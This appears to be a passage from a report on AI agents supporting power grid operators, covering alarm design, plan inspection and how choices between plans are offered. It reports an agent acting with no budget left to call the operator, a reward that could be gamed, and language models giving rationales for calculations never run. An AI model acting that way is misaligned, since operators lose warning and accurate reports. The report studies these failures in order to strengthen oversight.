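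The second agent used up its budget faster than the first, sending 0.78 alarms a day against 0.63. Its budget was below one, too low to call anyone, 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the first agent. In one January scenario it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, ran out of budget, and then carried out a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its usual layout. Marot and colleagues remark that it did not seem to know what it was doing. Xd_silly survived the same evening with four actions and failed only later in the week, when it still had enough budget for a valid alarm.

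A call budget is useful in training because it teaches an agent to be selective. A hard cap would be dangerous in a control room, because the operator would have no way to know that the agent had used up its calls, just as FirstEnergy's operators didn't know their alarm software had failed. A company that uses a budget should at least display the number of calls remaining and exempt the most serious alarms.

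The competition's only penalty for a needless alarm was that it used up part of the budget. Xd_silly ran the grid for about 132 simulated days at 0.63 alarms a day, so it must have raised around 80 alarms, and it gave valid warning of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real trouble that the agent then resolved. Still, an operator would have answered about sixteen calls for every blackout the agent correctly announced. Real grids collapse far less often than the simulated one did, so almost no call on a real grid would be followed by a blackout. That may be tolerable at about one call every five shifts, but each call then has to be useful to the operator even when no blackout follows.

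The rules also gave a blackout with a perfectly timed alarm the same 100 alarm points as no blackout, so an agent might have learned to raise an alarm and then let the blackout happen. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the scenarios where the two agents failed and found no sign of it.

### Better agents fail in less obvious ways

Many alarms came exactly ten minutes ahead, and Marot and colleagues report that these late alarms often followed an attack on a heavily used high-voltage line. In the simulator, an overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, so an agent that waits for an overload before it calls has lost most of the time available. To warn earlier, the agent has to work out, while a line is still in service, what would happen if that line failed.

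Marot and colleagues tested this with two simple alarm rules. The first raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, and raised an alarm if the predicted overload exceeded a threshold. They paired each rule with two agents, one that did nothing and an expert agent that simulated many actions before choosing one. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios, so there were 24 blackouts to predict for each pairing.

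| Agent | Blackouts with a valid alarm, first rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Simulates many actions | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Looking ahead helped both agents, but it helped the expert agent much less. If nobody acts, an overload on a weakened grid nearly always ends in collapse, so a simple rule can predict it. An expert agent clears many such overloads, so the rule wastes its limited calls to the operator on problems that the agent then solves. The remaining blackouts have more complicated causes.

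*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in about 40,000 failures on the 118-substation grid. The researchers ran three agents, one of which did nothing, and sorted the failures into five groups by the state of the grid five minutes before failure. In the group with the most disconnected lines, which accounted for 30 percent of the failures, the most heavily loaded line carried 143 percent of its limit on average. More than half of the do-nothing agent's failures were in this group. In the largest group, with 39 percent of the failures, the agent had rearranged five or six substations on average, and the most heavily loaded line was at only 103 percent of its limit.

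An alarm that monitors only loads would treat a grid at 103 percent as a minor overload, even five minutes before collapse, though the agent may have used up its good options in reaching that state. Bainbridge warned about hidden faults of this kind. Developers also have to retest the alarm after every improvement to the agent, and retune it if necessary, because the remaining failures will be different.

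### The 2023 competition and alerts for single lines

The 2021 alarm required the agent to predict when the grid would collapse, which was nearly impossible because collapse often depended on an attack that struck at random. In the 2023 competition, agents instead had to raise an alert if they might not be able to handle a line failure within the next hour, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, whose agent won. Each alert refers to one line.

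This is a better fit for a control room. The agent no longer has to predict whether a line will fail, only whether it could cope if the line did, which operators already ask of the grid under the N-1 rule. The operator also learns which line to worry about. An example agent in Grid2Op (2023) shows the basic method. It simulates the loss of each line that can be attacked and raises alerts for the worst cases.

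The 2023 version also penalized needless alerts. Grid2Op includes a training reward that is calculated after each attack. If the agent suffers a blackout within an hour of the attack, it gains 2 points if it had raised an alert for the attacked line and loses 10 if it had not. If it survives the hour, it loses 1 point if it had raised an alert and gains 1 if it had not.

Let $p$ be the probability of a blackout within an hour if the line fails. An alert then earns $2p - (1-p)$ points on average and silence earns $-10p + (1-p)$. The alert is the better choice when

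$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

This reward penalises a missed alert six times as heavily as a needless one, so an agent that maximised it would call the operator whenever it estimated more than about a 14 percent chance of failure. Close to that threshold, six alerts in seven would be needless. Whoever sets the penalties therefore influences how often operators receive needless alerts. A network company should choose them with its operators instead of accepting a simulator's default settings.

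Grid2Op (2023) bases 60 percent of the final score on operation, 25 percent on alerts and 15 percent on the use of renewable energy. Artelys won the competition because of its alert score of 61.13, compared with 48.97 for the runner-up and 46.55 for the third-placed entrant. The runner-up ran the grid slightly better and curtailed less wind and solar power, but finished 0.85 points behind overall. The alert scores combine missed and needless alerts into one number, so they do not show how often an alert was right.

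### Failure prediction and confidence estimates

Developers can train a second model, instead of writing rules, to recognise situations in which the agent tends to fail. SupremaciaChina's alarm model, an early example, improved the alarm score by a few points when its developers combined it with their rules. Lehna and colleagues took the approach further with a model that uses the state of the grid to predict whether the agent will survive or will fail in 25, 15 or 5 minutes. The best of the five methods they compared, which combines many small decision trees, identified the correct outcome of these four in 82 percent of cases and distinguished survival from failure in 87 percent.

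These accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often the model would disturb an operator, because half of the observations in the data came shortly before a failure, whereas on a real grid almost none do. If the model were wrong about 13 percent of safe situations and checked the grid every five minutes, it would raise about 37 false alarms a day, while the 2021 budget allowed 1.5. The true number would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately took their safe examples from heavily loaded moments, which are harder to tell from the dangerous ones.

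The lead times are also short. A warning 25 minutes ahead falls within the competition's window, and one 5 minutes ahead is useful only for an action the operator has already prepared.

Another approach is to have the agent estimate its own uncertainty. The score that a policy gives its top action must be calibrated before it can be used as a measure of confidence, because a neural network can give a high score to a wrong answer. When a calibrated model gives actions an 80 percent chance of working, about 80 percent of them work. A rule such as "call the operator below 80 percent" has a predictable effect only if the scores are calibrated.

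The European project AI4REALNET works on both approaches. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for October 2024 to September 2025, mentions graph neural networks for better failure prediction, and evidential networks and conformal prediction for uncertainty. Evidential networks estimate both the prediction and how much evidence supports it. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on past cases to put a range around each new prediction, wide enough to contain the true value in, say, 90 percent of cases. That guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, so it does not cover rare events, when the operator most needs the warning.

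The report gives no figures for how well these methods work. The project's February 2026 slides for LF Energy list failure prediction and uncertainty modelling among the "alarm functions" of its AINETUS software. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still lists calibrated uncertainty that an operator can act on as an open research direction for power systems. So the components exist, but nobody has yet shown that they call an operator at the right moments.

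### Five reasons to call

An agent may call the operator for quite different reasons, and the operator needs to know which one applies. Researchers, however, often treat every agent alarm as a sign of low confidence.

The most solid reason for the agent to call the operator is that it has found no safe plan, because every candidate it simulated leaves something over its limit. The operator can check this claim, and it involves no probability. If the agent runs the same search for every failure on the company's list, it can call before anything has gone wrong, much as the 2023 alerts did. However, the agent searches only its own shortlist of actions, and it will not call if it wrongly believes that a plan works.

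A predicted failure is a statistical judgement that the present situation resembles earlier ones that ended badly, perhaps for reasons that no single measurement reveals. Such a prediction can catch cases where the agent still has a plan but is heading for trouble, like the rearranged grids at 103 percent. However, it is harder for the operator to verify, and it depends on which agent the model learned from.

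Low confidence concerns the agent's choice, not the state of the grid. The agent may have several workable plans and no reliable way to rank them. Marot and colleagues distinguish passive and active uses of confidence. In the passive use, the system shows a confidence level beside each plan. In the active use, it warns the user, as automated cars do when the driver has to take over. The passive use is probably enough if there is plenty of time and all the plans are safe.

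An unfamiliar state is one that the agent's training did not cover, for example because a new substation has opened or three lines are out for maintenance at once. The agent's own confidence is least reliable in these states, so the check for them must compare the state with the training data rather than rely on that confidence. Topology changes make the problem worse because each one alters the network the agent has to interpret. Researchers had been building graph neural network controllers for years before *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of whether these networks can still control a grid whose configuration lies outside their training.

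Missing data is the simplest trigger to build, because checking the age of each measurement requires no machine learning. The competitions never tested it. In 2021, the agents received the complete state of the grid at every step. A real control room loses measurements when a communication link fails, and forecasts arrive late. An agent that replaces missing measurements with their last known values may keep producing plausible plans for a grid whose state has since changed.

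| Reason for the call | What it means | A sensible first step for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No safe plan found | The agent's shortlist has no remedy | Look beyond it, for example to redispatch or help from a neighbouring company |
| Predicted failure | Similar situations have ended badly | Check which single failure would do the most damage |
| Low confidence | The agent cannot rank its plans reliably | Test the leading plans in a separate simulation tool |
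| Unfamiliar state | The agent's training does not cover this case | Distrust its plans, and also its silence |
| Missing data | The agent cannot see part of the network | Restore the data or watch that area by hand |

### Requirements that a tester can check

The network company has to set the numbers for its own control room, but it can write the requirements so that each has a clear pass or fail.

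1. **Lead time.** The agent shall raise its alarm at least $T$ minutes before the last time to decide, where $T$ is the time that the company's own operators needed in simulator trials to understand such a situation. The tester replays past and simulated failures and counts how many alarms came in time. Failures that follow the sudden loss of a line need a separate count, since most late alarms in 2021 were of this kind.

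2. **Content.** Every alarm shall state its reason, the line or substation concerned and the time remaining. The tester compares the named location with the place where the trouble actually began, and the agent has to do clearly better than chance.

3. **Rate.** Agent alarms and equipment alarms together shall stay within the company's limit per operator, both on average and in the busiest ten minutes. The tester measures this during a simulated storm as well as on a quiet day.

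4. **Needless alarms.** The company shall set down in writing how many needless alarms it accepts for each failure that the agent announces in time. The tester uses data in which failures are about as rare as in real operation, or corrects the result for the difference.

5. **Budget.** A limit on the number of alarms shall never block one that reports a coming violation with no safe plan. The tester uses up the budget on purpose and then creates such a violation.

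6. **Missing data.** When a measurement or forecast is older than its permitted age, the agent shall report this at its next step and mark every plan that depends on it. The tester cuts one data link at a time, and then several together.

7. **Unfamiliar states.** The agent shall raise an alarm in network configurations that its training did not cover. The tester keeps a set of these hidden from the developers and includes some in which the agent's plans happen to look reasonable.

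8. **Failure of the alarm itself.** A watchdog outside the agent shall sound an audible alarm within a fixed number of seconds if the agent stops, reads stale data or cannot reach the operator's screen. The tester causes each of these faults during a quiet period, when the operator has no other reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

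## What must the operator be able to check before accepting a plan?

A plan is a prediction of what the network will do if somebody carries out certain steps. How well an operator can test it depends on what the agent displays and what other sources of information the control room has.

### What an inspectable plan contains

The two parallel lines from the first section, A and B, each carry 60 megawatts and have a limit of 100. Suppose A needs an urgent repair, and an identical third line, C, has just returned from maintenance. The agent proposes to take A out of service and put C in. Two lines carry 60 megawatts each both before and after the change, so a display that compares only the start with the end shows nothing wrong. But if the operator disconnects A first, B has to carry all 120 megawatts, 20 above its limit, until C is connected. If the operator connects C first, the three lines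 briefly carry 40 megawatts each, well below their limits.

Even with its steps in the right order, the plan doesn't cover the failure of B during the repair, which would leave C carrying 120 megawatts. The operator will see that the plan needs a further step, such as 20 megawatts of redispatch, only if the display shows the effect of losing each remaining line after the last step. On a test grid with 186 lines, checking the loss of each line after every step of a three-step plan takes 558 simulations. That is too many results for an operator to read, so the display has to show the worst one for each step and let the operator open the rest.

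An inspectable plan therefore has eight parts. The operator can verify some of them and has to take others on trust.

| Part of the plan | How the operator can check it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The problem it addresses | Compare it with the control room's own measurements and alarms | The forecast, if the overload is still hours away |
| Each step, in order | Compare it with breaker positions and the work schedule | That the equipment will respond |
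| Flows after each step | Run the steps in a separate power-flow tool | The network model, if both tools use the same one |
| Result after any single failure | Rerun the worst cases in that tool | That the list of failures is complete |
| Side effects, such as low voltage or cost | Simulate the voltage and look up the prices | Effects in neighbouring networks |
| Age of the data | Read the time stamps | Measurements that are recent but wrong |
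| Confidence | Compare earlier confidence figures with what happened | Almost everything, at the moment of decision |
| What was not modelled | Compare the list with local knowledge | Omissions that the developers did not notice |

Most of these checks depend on the simulation tool that grid operators already use to test their own ideas. The tool will reveal a miscalculation or a badly ordered step, but if a breaker is recorded as closed when it is open, the tool and the agent will probably both be wrong in the same way. To confirm the breaker's position, operators need a separate source, such as a call to the substation or a second measurement. Without one, they can still check whether the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out, since a mismatch points to bad data.

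### An early example from enliteAI

The Vienna company enliteAI built the agent that won the 2022 Learning to Run a Power Network competition, then turned it into an assistant for a human operator. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent searches.

The method comes from AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A trained policy suggests promising topology changes. The agent simulates one, then tries further changes from the resulting grid state, building a tree of possible futures. Some branches end in a blackout, while others reach a state in which the grid runs safely for a while without further action. When the agent has found enough of these safe states, it stops searching and prefers the action whose branch keeps the grid running longest.

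The assistant's monitoring program starts this search when the grid leaves its safe state, for example because a line is about to exceed its limit. The operator then receives a ranked list of candidates, tests them in a load-flow simulation and confirms one. Each candidate can also come with an analysis of what would happen if the grid then lost a single element. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recommendations take less than three seconds, so an operator who has ten minutes can spend nearly all of that time checking them.

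The 2022 paper also shows how much simulation can improve on a policy's top choice. In tests on 52 simulated weeks with ten random variations each, an agent that always carried out the top choice kept the grid running for 50.4 percent of the time steps. An agent that simulated the policy's 25 best suggestions and took the one that left the least congestion reached 65.3 percent, and the simulations added about 20 milliseconds per step. An operator who approves the top suggestion without simulating the alternatives would therefore give up a large improvement to save very little time.

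A full tree search did better still, at 76.9 percent, but it had access to the simulated grid's actual future, so the researchers present it as an upper bound. In normal use the agent has only forecasts of demand, generation and weather, so a plan that passes every simulation may still fail.

### How far to trust the forecast

Fuxjäger and colleagues tested how plans perform when the forecast is wrong by making plans for one forecast and applying them to four other futures. In two, all wind farms produced 10 percent more or less than expected. In the other two, wind power rose by 25 percent in one half of the grid and fell by 25 percent in the other. More than 75 percent of the topology actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share did much worse than doing nothing, and the researchers call the resulting overloads potentially disastrous.

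An average can hide the few cases in which a plan fails. If a plan works in 19 of 20 futures and blacks out a city in the other, "95 percent confidence" is a poor description of it. The operator needs to know how many futures the agent tried, in how many the plan worked, and what happened in the worst one. The operator can also check these figures by rerunning the worst case.

A score from the policy is much harder to use. "80 percent" may mean that the plan will probably work, that it is probably the best plan, or only that the network ranked it highly. Even a well-calibrated score may not improve decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust a model more when it deserved it, but did not by themselves make the joint decisions of person and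 model more accurate. It also suggests that, for decisions to improve, the person has to know something the model does not. Grid operators often do, which is a reason to expect more benefit in a control room than in that experiment, though nobody seems to have measured it there.

GridOptions, which TenneT's operators already use, did not yet quantify uncertainty when Leyli-abadi and colleagues described it in 2025, nor did it let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's suggestions. Such a what-if function would help operators check a plan as well as choose one, because they could change one step and see from the flows what the plan depends on. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also propose alerts, for example when the tool recommends an action for the first time.

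### One screen in place of many

The operator who receives all this information is already watching a lot of screens. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based on observation in TenneT's control room, describes operators who have to cross-check scattered tools and piece together what they mean. They do this under time pressure when forecasts turn out wrong.

In 2020, Marot and colleagues at RTE argued that the traditional approach of supervising equipment through separate applications could not keep up with a more complicated grid. They proposed hypervision, which organises the display around tasks. An operator dealing with an overload would see the affected lines, the forecast, the remaining time and the candidate plans together. InteractiveAI, an open-source platform from the French research institute IRT SystemX, applies the same idea by showing events, their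 context and the agent's recommendations in one interface.

Hypervision makes checking quicker but could also make it less independent. Koster describes it as the central and potentially the only interface between operators and the power system. If the agent's software also selects and summarises what appears on that screen, one error can affect both the plan and the evidence used to check it. Operators might then lack what Skitka's students had, gauges that were always right. A network company that adopts hypervision should therefore preserve operators' access to the raw measurements and to a simulation tool that takes no data from the agent's software. Operators will use these only if they can reach them in seconds, so a link beside each plan is better than a separate terminal.

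### When to show what

Screen space and attention are limited, so designers also need a way to decide what to leave out. The Joint Control Framework is a method for describing how people and machines share a task over time. Designers place each perception, decision and action on a timeline and assign it to one of six levels. From lowest to highest, the levels are physical equipment such as a breaker, specific plans, reusable types of plan, values such as cost and safety, goals, and the frame, which is the kind of situation the operator thinks they are facing.

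In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) applied the method after two sessions in which TenneT operators reasoned aloud. They found that the required information depended mainly on how much time was left and how uncertain the forecast was.

During an unplanned outage, uncertainty is low and time is short. In the researchers' scenario, the operator opens the plans already prepared for that outage and requests a quick recalculation that uses the newest data and also covers the loss of a second element. The operator limits the calculation to one region and under five minutes, compares the results and picks a plan. The screen should show concrete steps and their effects, and little else. A day ahead, forecasts may differ on where congestion will occur. The operator then has to compare possible situations and look for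 a strategy that works in several of them, and a single detailed plan would give a false impression of certainty.

The paper describes these design patterns but does not measure whether they help operators catch more wrong plans. They suggest that one fixed plan display will serve neither case well. An operator with four minutes left should not have to scroll past a comparison of weather scenarios.

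### Showing the limits of safe action

Ecological interface design displays the limits within which any action must stay, whoever proposes it. Mussi and colleagues recommend combining it with the Joint Control Framework, because it determines what to show and how, while the framework determines when.

In the two-line example, the transfer has to fall by at least 20 megawatts for the grid to survive the loss of either line. Suppose the plant at the sending end can reduce its output by at most 35 megawatts in the time available. An ecological display would show the range from 20 to 35 as a band and the agent's proposal as a mark. A mark at 22 is acceptable but close to the edge. If the expected demand at the receiving end rises by 5 megawatts, the band starts at 25 and the mark falls outside it. The operator can see all this without knowing how the agent arrived at 22.

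In an air traffic control experiment, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological Interface Design*, had sixteen participants supervise an automated system that gave advice, some of it faulty, on how to keep aircraft apart. The display showed which combinations of heading and speed would bring an aircraft too close to another. In a complex traffic scenario, participants detected and diagnosed the faults significantly better when the display made the links between its elements explicit. But making the links explicit also seemed to encourage participants to take over from the automation whether or not the advice was faulty.

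The display helped people recognise bad advice but may also have led them to reject some good advice. Sixteen people is a small sample, and Borst also co-wrote the article that recommends the method for critical infrastructure. The extra interventions need not be harmful if the operator's own solution is as good as the agent's, as can happen in air traffic, where several headings may work equally well. But a grid operator who replaces a tested topology change with a quick improvisation may do damage. The result at least shows that a company testing a new display should count how often operators reject correct plans.

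The air traffic display can show the controller's choice on a flat diagram because two numbers, heading and speed, describe it. The possible arrangements of a large substation have no natural order to plot along an axis. Ecological displays should therefore suit redispatch better than topology changes. For topology changes, designers could still show the limits on an action's results, such as the remaining margin on each line.

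### Do explanations improve decisions?

A reinforcement-learning policy outputs an action without an explanation, but researchers have developed several ways to supply one. One method marks the measurements that most influenced the choice, such as the load on a particular line. Another trains a small decision tree, whose rules people can read, to imitate the policy. Developers can also build the agent in layers. In an example from Mussi and colleagues, the operator first sees the aim of reducing the load in a region by 20 percent and then how starting local generators and rerouting power will achieve it.

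*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that provide testable evidence from stories that only justify a result afterwards. A highlighted measurement may accurately show why the policy chose an action without showing whether the action will work. A simulated flow after each step is evidence about the grid itself, and the operator can reproduce it.

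In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint result beyond what the AI's answer alone achieved.

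*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite in some conditions. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made participants less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check. The benefit shrank when the explanation took a lot of effort to follow. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

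The two sets of results seem to differ because of how much effort checking took. Anyone can follow a path drawn through a maze and see whether it runs into a wall. A few highlighted words in a review do not settle whether the review is positive, so the reader has to judge the whole review themselves, and many people accept the answer instead. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the wider literature and argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice.

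None of these participants was running a power grid. Professionals with more at stake might make more effort, but they also have less time. Skraaning and Jamieson found a contrast between single components and procedures, which fits this account because a procedure with ten steps is harder to check than one valve. Vaccaro and colleagues found a link between explanations and larger gains, which fits less well, but their finding does not separate cases where the advice was wrong from cases where it was right.

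For remedial actions, a before-and-after picture of the flows is the closest equivalent to a drawn path. It should have the main place on the screen, with an explanation of the policy's reasoning available in a secondary view for operators who want to know why the policy produced a strange plan. Developers should not count that explanation as a safeguard until they have shown that operators accept fewer wrong plans when they have it.

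### Language models: a fluent rationale is not evidence

The problem is worse with an agent built on a language model, because the model can produce a convincing reason for any plan, including a bad one, and that reason may describe calculations that nobody ran.

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten language models, without tools, on 200 deliberately difficult power-system questions. The models answered 39.35 percent correctly. They did worst at identifying which operating limits a grid violated, the category most relevant to approving a plan, where only 21.75 percent of answers were correct. Several of the models were small, but even the best, GPT-5.4, scored only 62.5 percent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results are more a warning about relying on models without tools than a measure of current models' limits.

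The models correctly handled 41.43 percent of the questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, against 77.89 percent of comparable questions that could be answered. The instructions did not encourage the models to indicate when they could not answer, and a developer could change that. The difference still matters because an operator cannot tell from an answer's tone that a key measurement was missing.

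A wrong plan can also look better than a right one. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* includes a test of car-charging schedules for 20 days at a site with a 50-kilowatt power limit. The best possible schedules, from a conventional solver, cost an average of $100.83 a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6's schedules, made without the solver, averaged only $62.84 because they left 265 kilowatt-hours undelivered, compared with 28 for the solver's. GPT-4o's schedules had an average peak of 76.9 kilowatts, far over the limit. When either model passed the problem to the solver and reported the result, its schedules matched the best ones on all 20 days.

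The remedy in that test is the same rule GridMind follows, that the model may report only calculated numbers. Developers can try to enforce this rule by instructing the model, or they can have other software supply the numbers. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) took the second approach in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, using a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid that receives operational measurements. The language model chooses which analysis to run and with what settings. A separate software layer runs the analysis and inserts the results into the answer, each with its unit and time.

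With the layer in place, every number that reached the user came from the underlying calculations in 1,416 runs with four language models, some under deliberate attack. Without it, the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of one model's answers. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, which is too short a delay to be a reason against using it.

The grid-planning studies showed that an agent can give correct figures that answer the wrong question. In a separate set of 590 runs with the layer in place, Mylonas and colleagues' main model did not complete the task successfully in about one in sixteen. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a system for studying new grid connections that is unrelated to GridMind, picked the right tool in 84 percent of 50 scenarios. The display must therefore show which calculation the agent ran, on which part of the grid and for what time. The operator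 should also check which calculation supports any general remark. "This has no effect on neighbouring substations" contains no number for a filter to catch, but it takes a calculation to establish whether it is true.

### Testing the plan before the operator sees it

Software can do some of the checking in advance. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidate plans, which existing grid tools then verify. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in a loop. One component writes a plan, and another carries it out on a copy of the network that has no connection to the real one. A validator then runs a new power-flow calculation to check whether the violations are gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan did not help, the system restores the copy and tries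 again.

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models on small test grids with up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four solved every scenario. The two smallest solved 63 and 44 percent with the same validator, which can reject bad plans but cannot make a weak model find good ones. The average time ranged from under 6 seconds to more than 16, which is short enough for most control-room decisions.

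A problem counts as "solved" here if the validator finds no violations on the grid after the plan is applied. The paper does not describe a test of what happens if another line then fails, so the plan that swaps line A for line C would pass. The largest grid had 69 nodes, and the permitted actions included adding batteries at chosen points, which no operator can do during a shift. The validator also uses a copy of the planner's network model, so it would not detect an error in that model.

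Automatic validation reduces the operator's work by filtering out obviously bad plans. It also makes the remaining errors rarer and harder to spot, which encourages automation bias. The label on a plan should therefore list the tests it has passed and any that were not run, such as "no overload after any single line failure, voltage not checked". A green tick with the word "validated" can lead the operator to assume that the software checked everything.

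### Requirements for inspection

As with alarms, the company sets the time limits and tolerances.

1. For every step, the display shall show the highest line load after that step and after the worst single failure that could follow it. The tester enters a plan that is safe at the start and the end but overloads a line in between.

2. The operator shall be able to send any plan to a separate simulation tool with one command and receive the result within a fixed number of seconds. The tester falsifies a flow in the agent's display and checks that the difference becomes visible.

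3. The display shall state how many alternative forecasts the agent tried and show the worst result. The tester uses a plan that works in all but one of them and fails badly in that one.

4. Every plan shall carry the time of its oldest essential measurement and a list of effects that the agent did not calculate. The tester delays one measurement and switches off one calculation, such as voltage, and looks for both on the screen.

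5. Every number in a language model's explanation shall link to the calculation that produced it, with its settings. The tester repeats a sample of the calculations and also looks for claims in words that have no calculation behind them.

6. If essential information is missing, the agent shall identify it and shall not present the plan as ready for approval. The tester removes items one at a time, including some that the agent could plausibly guess.

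7. Approval shall apply only to the exact steps and network state that the operator saw. Mylonas and colleagues do part of this with a single-use approval code tied to one user, one action and its settings. The tester changes a step, and then the state of the grid, between approval and execution, and the system must ask again.

8. In simulator trials with the time limits of real operation, operators shall reject a minimum share of planted wrong plans and accept a minimum share of correct ones. The company repeats the trial with each explanation feature switched off, and removes or redesigns any feature that raises the acceptance of right and wrong plans alike.

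## How should the choice between plans be offered?

An operator who has checked that a plan is safe still doesn't know whether a better one exists. Finding out depends on which other plans the agent shows, how it orders them, and whether the operator has thought about the problem before seeing any plans.

### Four designs

Suppose tomorrow's forecast shows that a line would carry 118 percent of its limit if another line failed. The agent has found several plans that would prevent the overload. A designer can offer the choice in four ways.

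| Design | What the operator has to work out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation, to accept or refuse | Whether this plan is good enough | The operator approves a bad plan, or refuses it and gets no help in finding another |
| A ranked list | Whether the first plan deserves its place | The operator takes the first plan, whose rank depends on priorities that somebody else set |
| An unranked set of different plans | Which advantages matter most on this occasion | There are too many plans to compare in the time available, or they are all alike |
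| Feedback on a plan that the operator drafts | What to do, and then how serious the evidence against it is | The operator has no idea to start from, runs out of time or clings to a first idea |

The operator's work increases from the first row to the last. A single recommendation is the quickest to handle, but it produced the errors in Skitka's experiments. A ranked list, which enliteAI's assistant provides, offers several options, but an operator in a hurry can treat the top entry as a single recommendation and ignore the rest.

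### Three good plans and no best one

Ranking plans requires a single scale, which grid plans don't have. TenneT identified four measures that matter when its operators plan the grid's layout for a day. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) define each measure as a number, and lower is better.

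The first is the worst loading under N-1, which is the highest load on any line, in any hour, after the worst single failure. The second is topological depth, the largest number of busbar couplers open at once. A busbar coupler is the switch that joins two busbars, and opening it splits the substation, which makes the grid more complex to run. The third is the number of switching actions, which is how many times the layout changes during the day, so a change involving three couplers at once counts as one. Switching wears out equipment and carries a small risk of failure or error. The fourth is the number of hours the grid spends away from its reference state, in which all couplers are closed.

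One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on all four numbers and better on at least one. With $f_1, \dots, f_4$ for the four numbers,

$$P \text{ dominates } Q \iff f_i(P) \le f_i(Q) \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } f_j(P) < f_j(Q) \text{ for some } j.$$

Here are five invented plans for tomorrow's overload:

| Plan | Worst loading | Couplers open at once | Layout changes | Hours away from reference |
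|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: split one substation all day | 97% | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| B: the same split, for six peak hours | 99% | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C: up to three splits, over twelve hours | 82% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| D: two splits, over eight hours | 99% | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Keep the reference state | 118% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan A needs the fewest changes, B spends the least time away from the reference state, and C leaves the most spare capacity on the lines. None of these three dominates another. Plan B dominates D, so the agent can discard D without asking anyone.

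The reference state would leave a line 18 percent over its limit, but no plan can dominate it because it scores zero on three of the four numbers. A plan can therefore be "optimal" in this technical sense and still be unsafe. The software has to separate the plans that meet the security limits from those that don't before the operator weighs their advantages.

The choice between A, B and C depends on circumstances. An operator who distrusts tomorrow's wind forecast may want the margin of C, while one who knows that a particular breaker has been sticking may prefer A. To rank the plans, a developer has to decide such matters in advance, for example with the score

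$$\text{loading} + a \times \text{changes} + b \times \text{hours away},$$

where the lowest total wins. With $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$, the totals for A, B and C are 109, 108 and 100, so C comes first. If $a$ rises to 10, they are 109, 122 and 128, and A wins. With both weights at 3, B wins with 123, against 169 for A and 130 for C. An operator who sees only the order of the list can't tell which of these priorities produced it.

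Groeneveld and colleagues calculated every undominated plan for one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid, within fixed limits on depth and switching. They found 163,807,652 plans but only 83 different combinations of the four numbers, an average of nearly two million plans per combination. A list of the ten best plans by any single score could easily contain ten that make the same trade-off.

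The day also shows how hard the trade-offs can be. In the reference state, the worst loading reached 144 percent. Every plan that stayed below 100 percent kept the grid out of the reference state for all 24 hours, so an operator who prefers to stay close to the familiar layout would have had to give up that preference completely to make the grid secure. The lowest achievable loading, about 80 percent, required five layout changes and up to three open couplers.

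A varied set of plans can still lack the ones that would solve the problem. The researchers ran an evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans by combining and altering them, for 30 minutes on the same problem. Its best setup found 9 of the 83 combinations, and no setup found a plan below 100 percent. The exact method found such plans, some with a single layout change, in under three minutes once the line loads had been calculated. An operator who saw only the evolutionary algorithm's plans might have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem and ordered redispatch. The researchers tested only one day, treated the forecast as certain and used a simplified power-flow calculation that ignores voltage.

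### How GridOptions builds its set of plans

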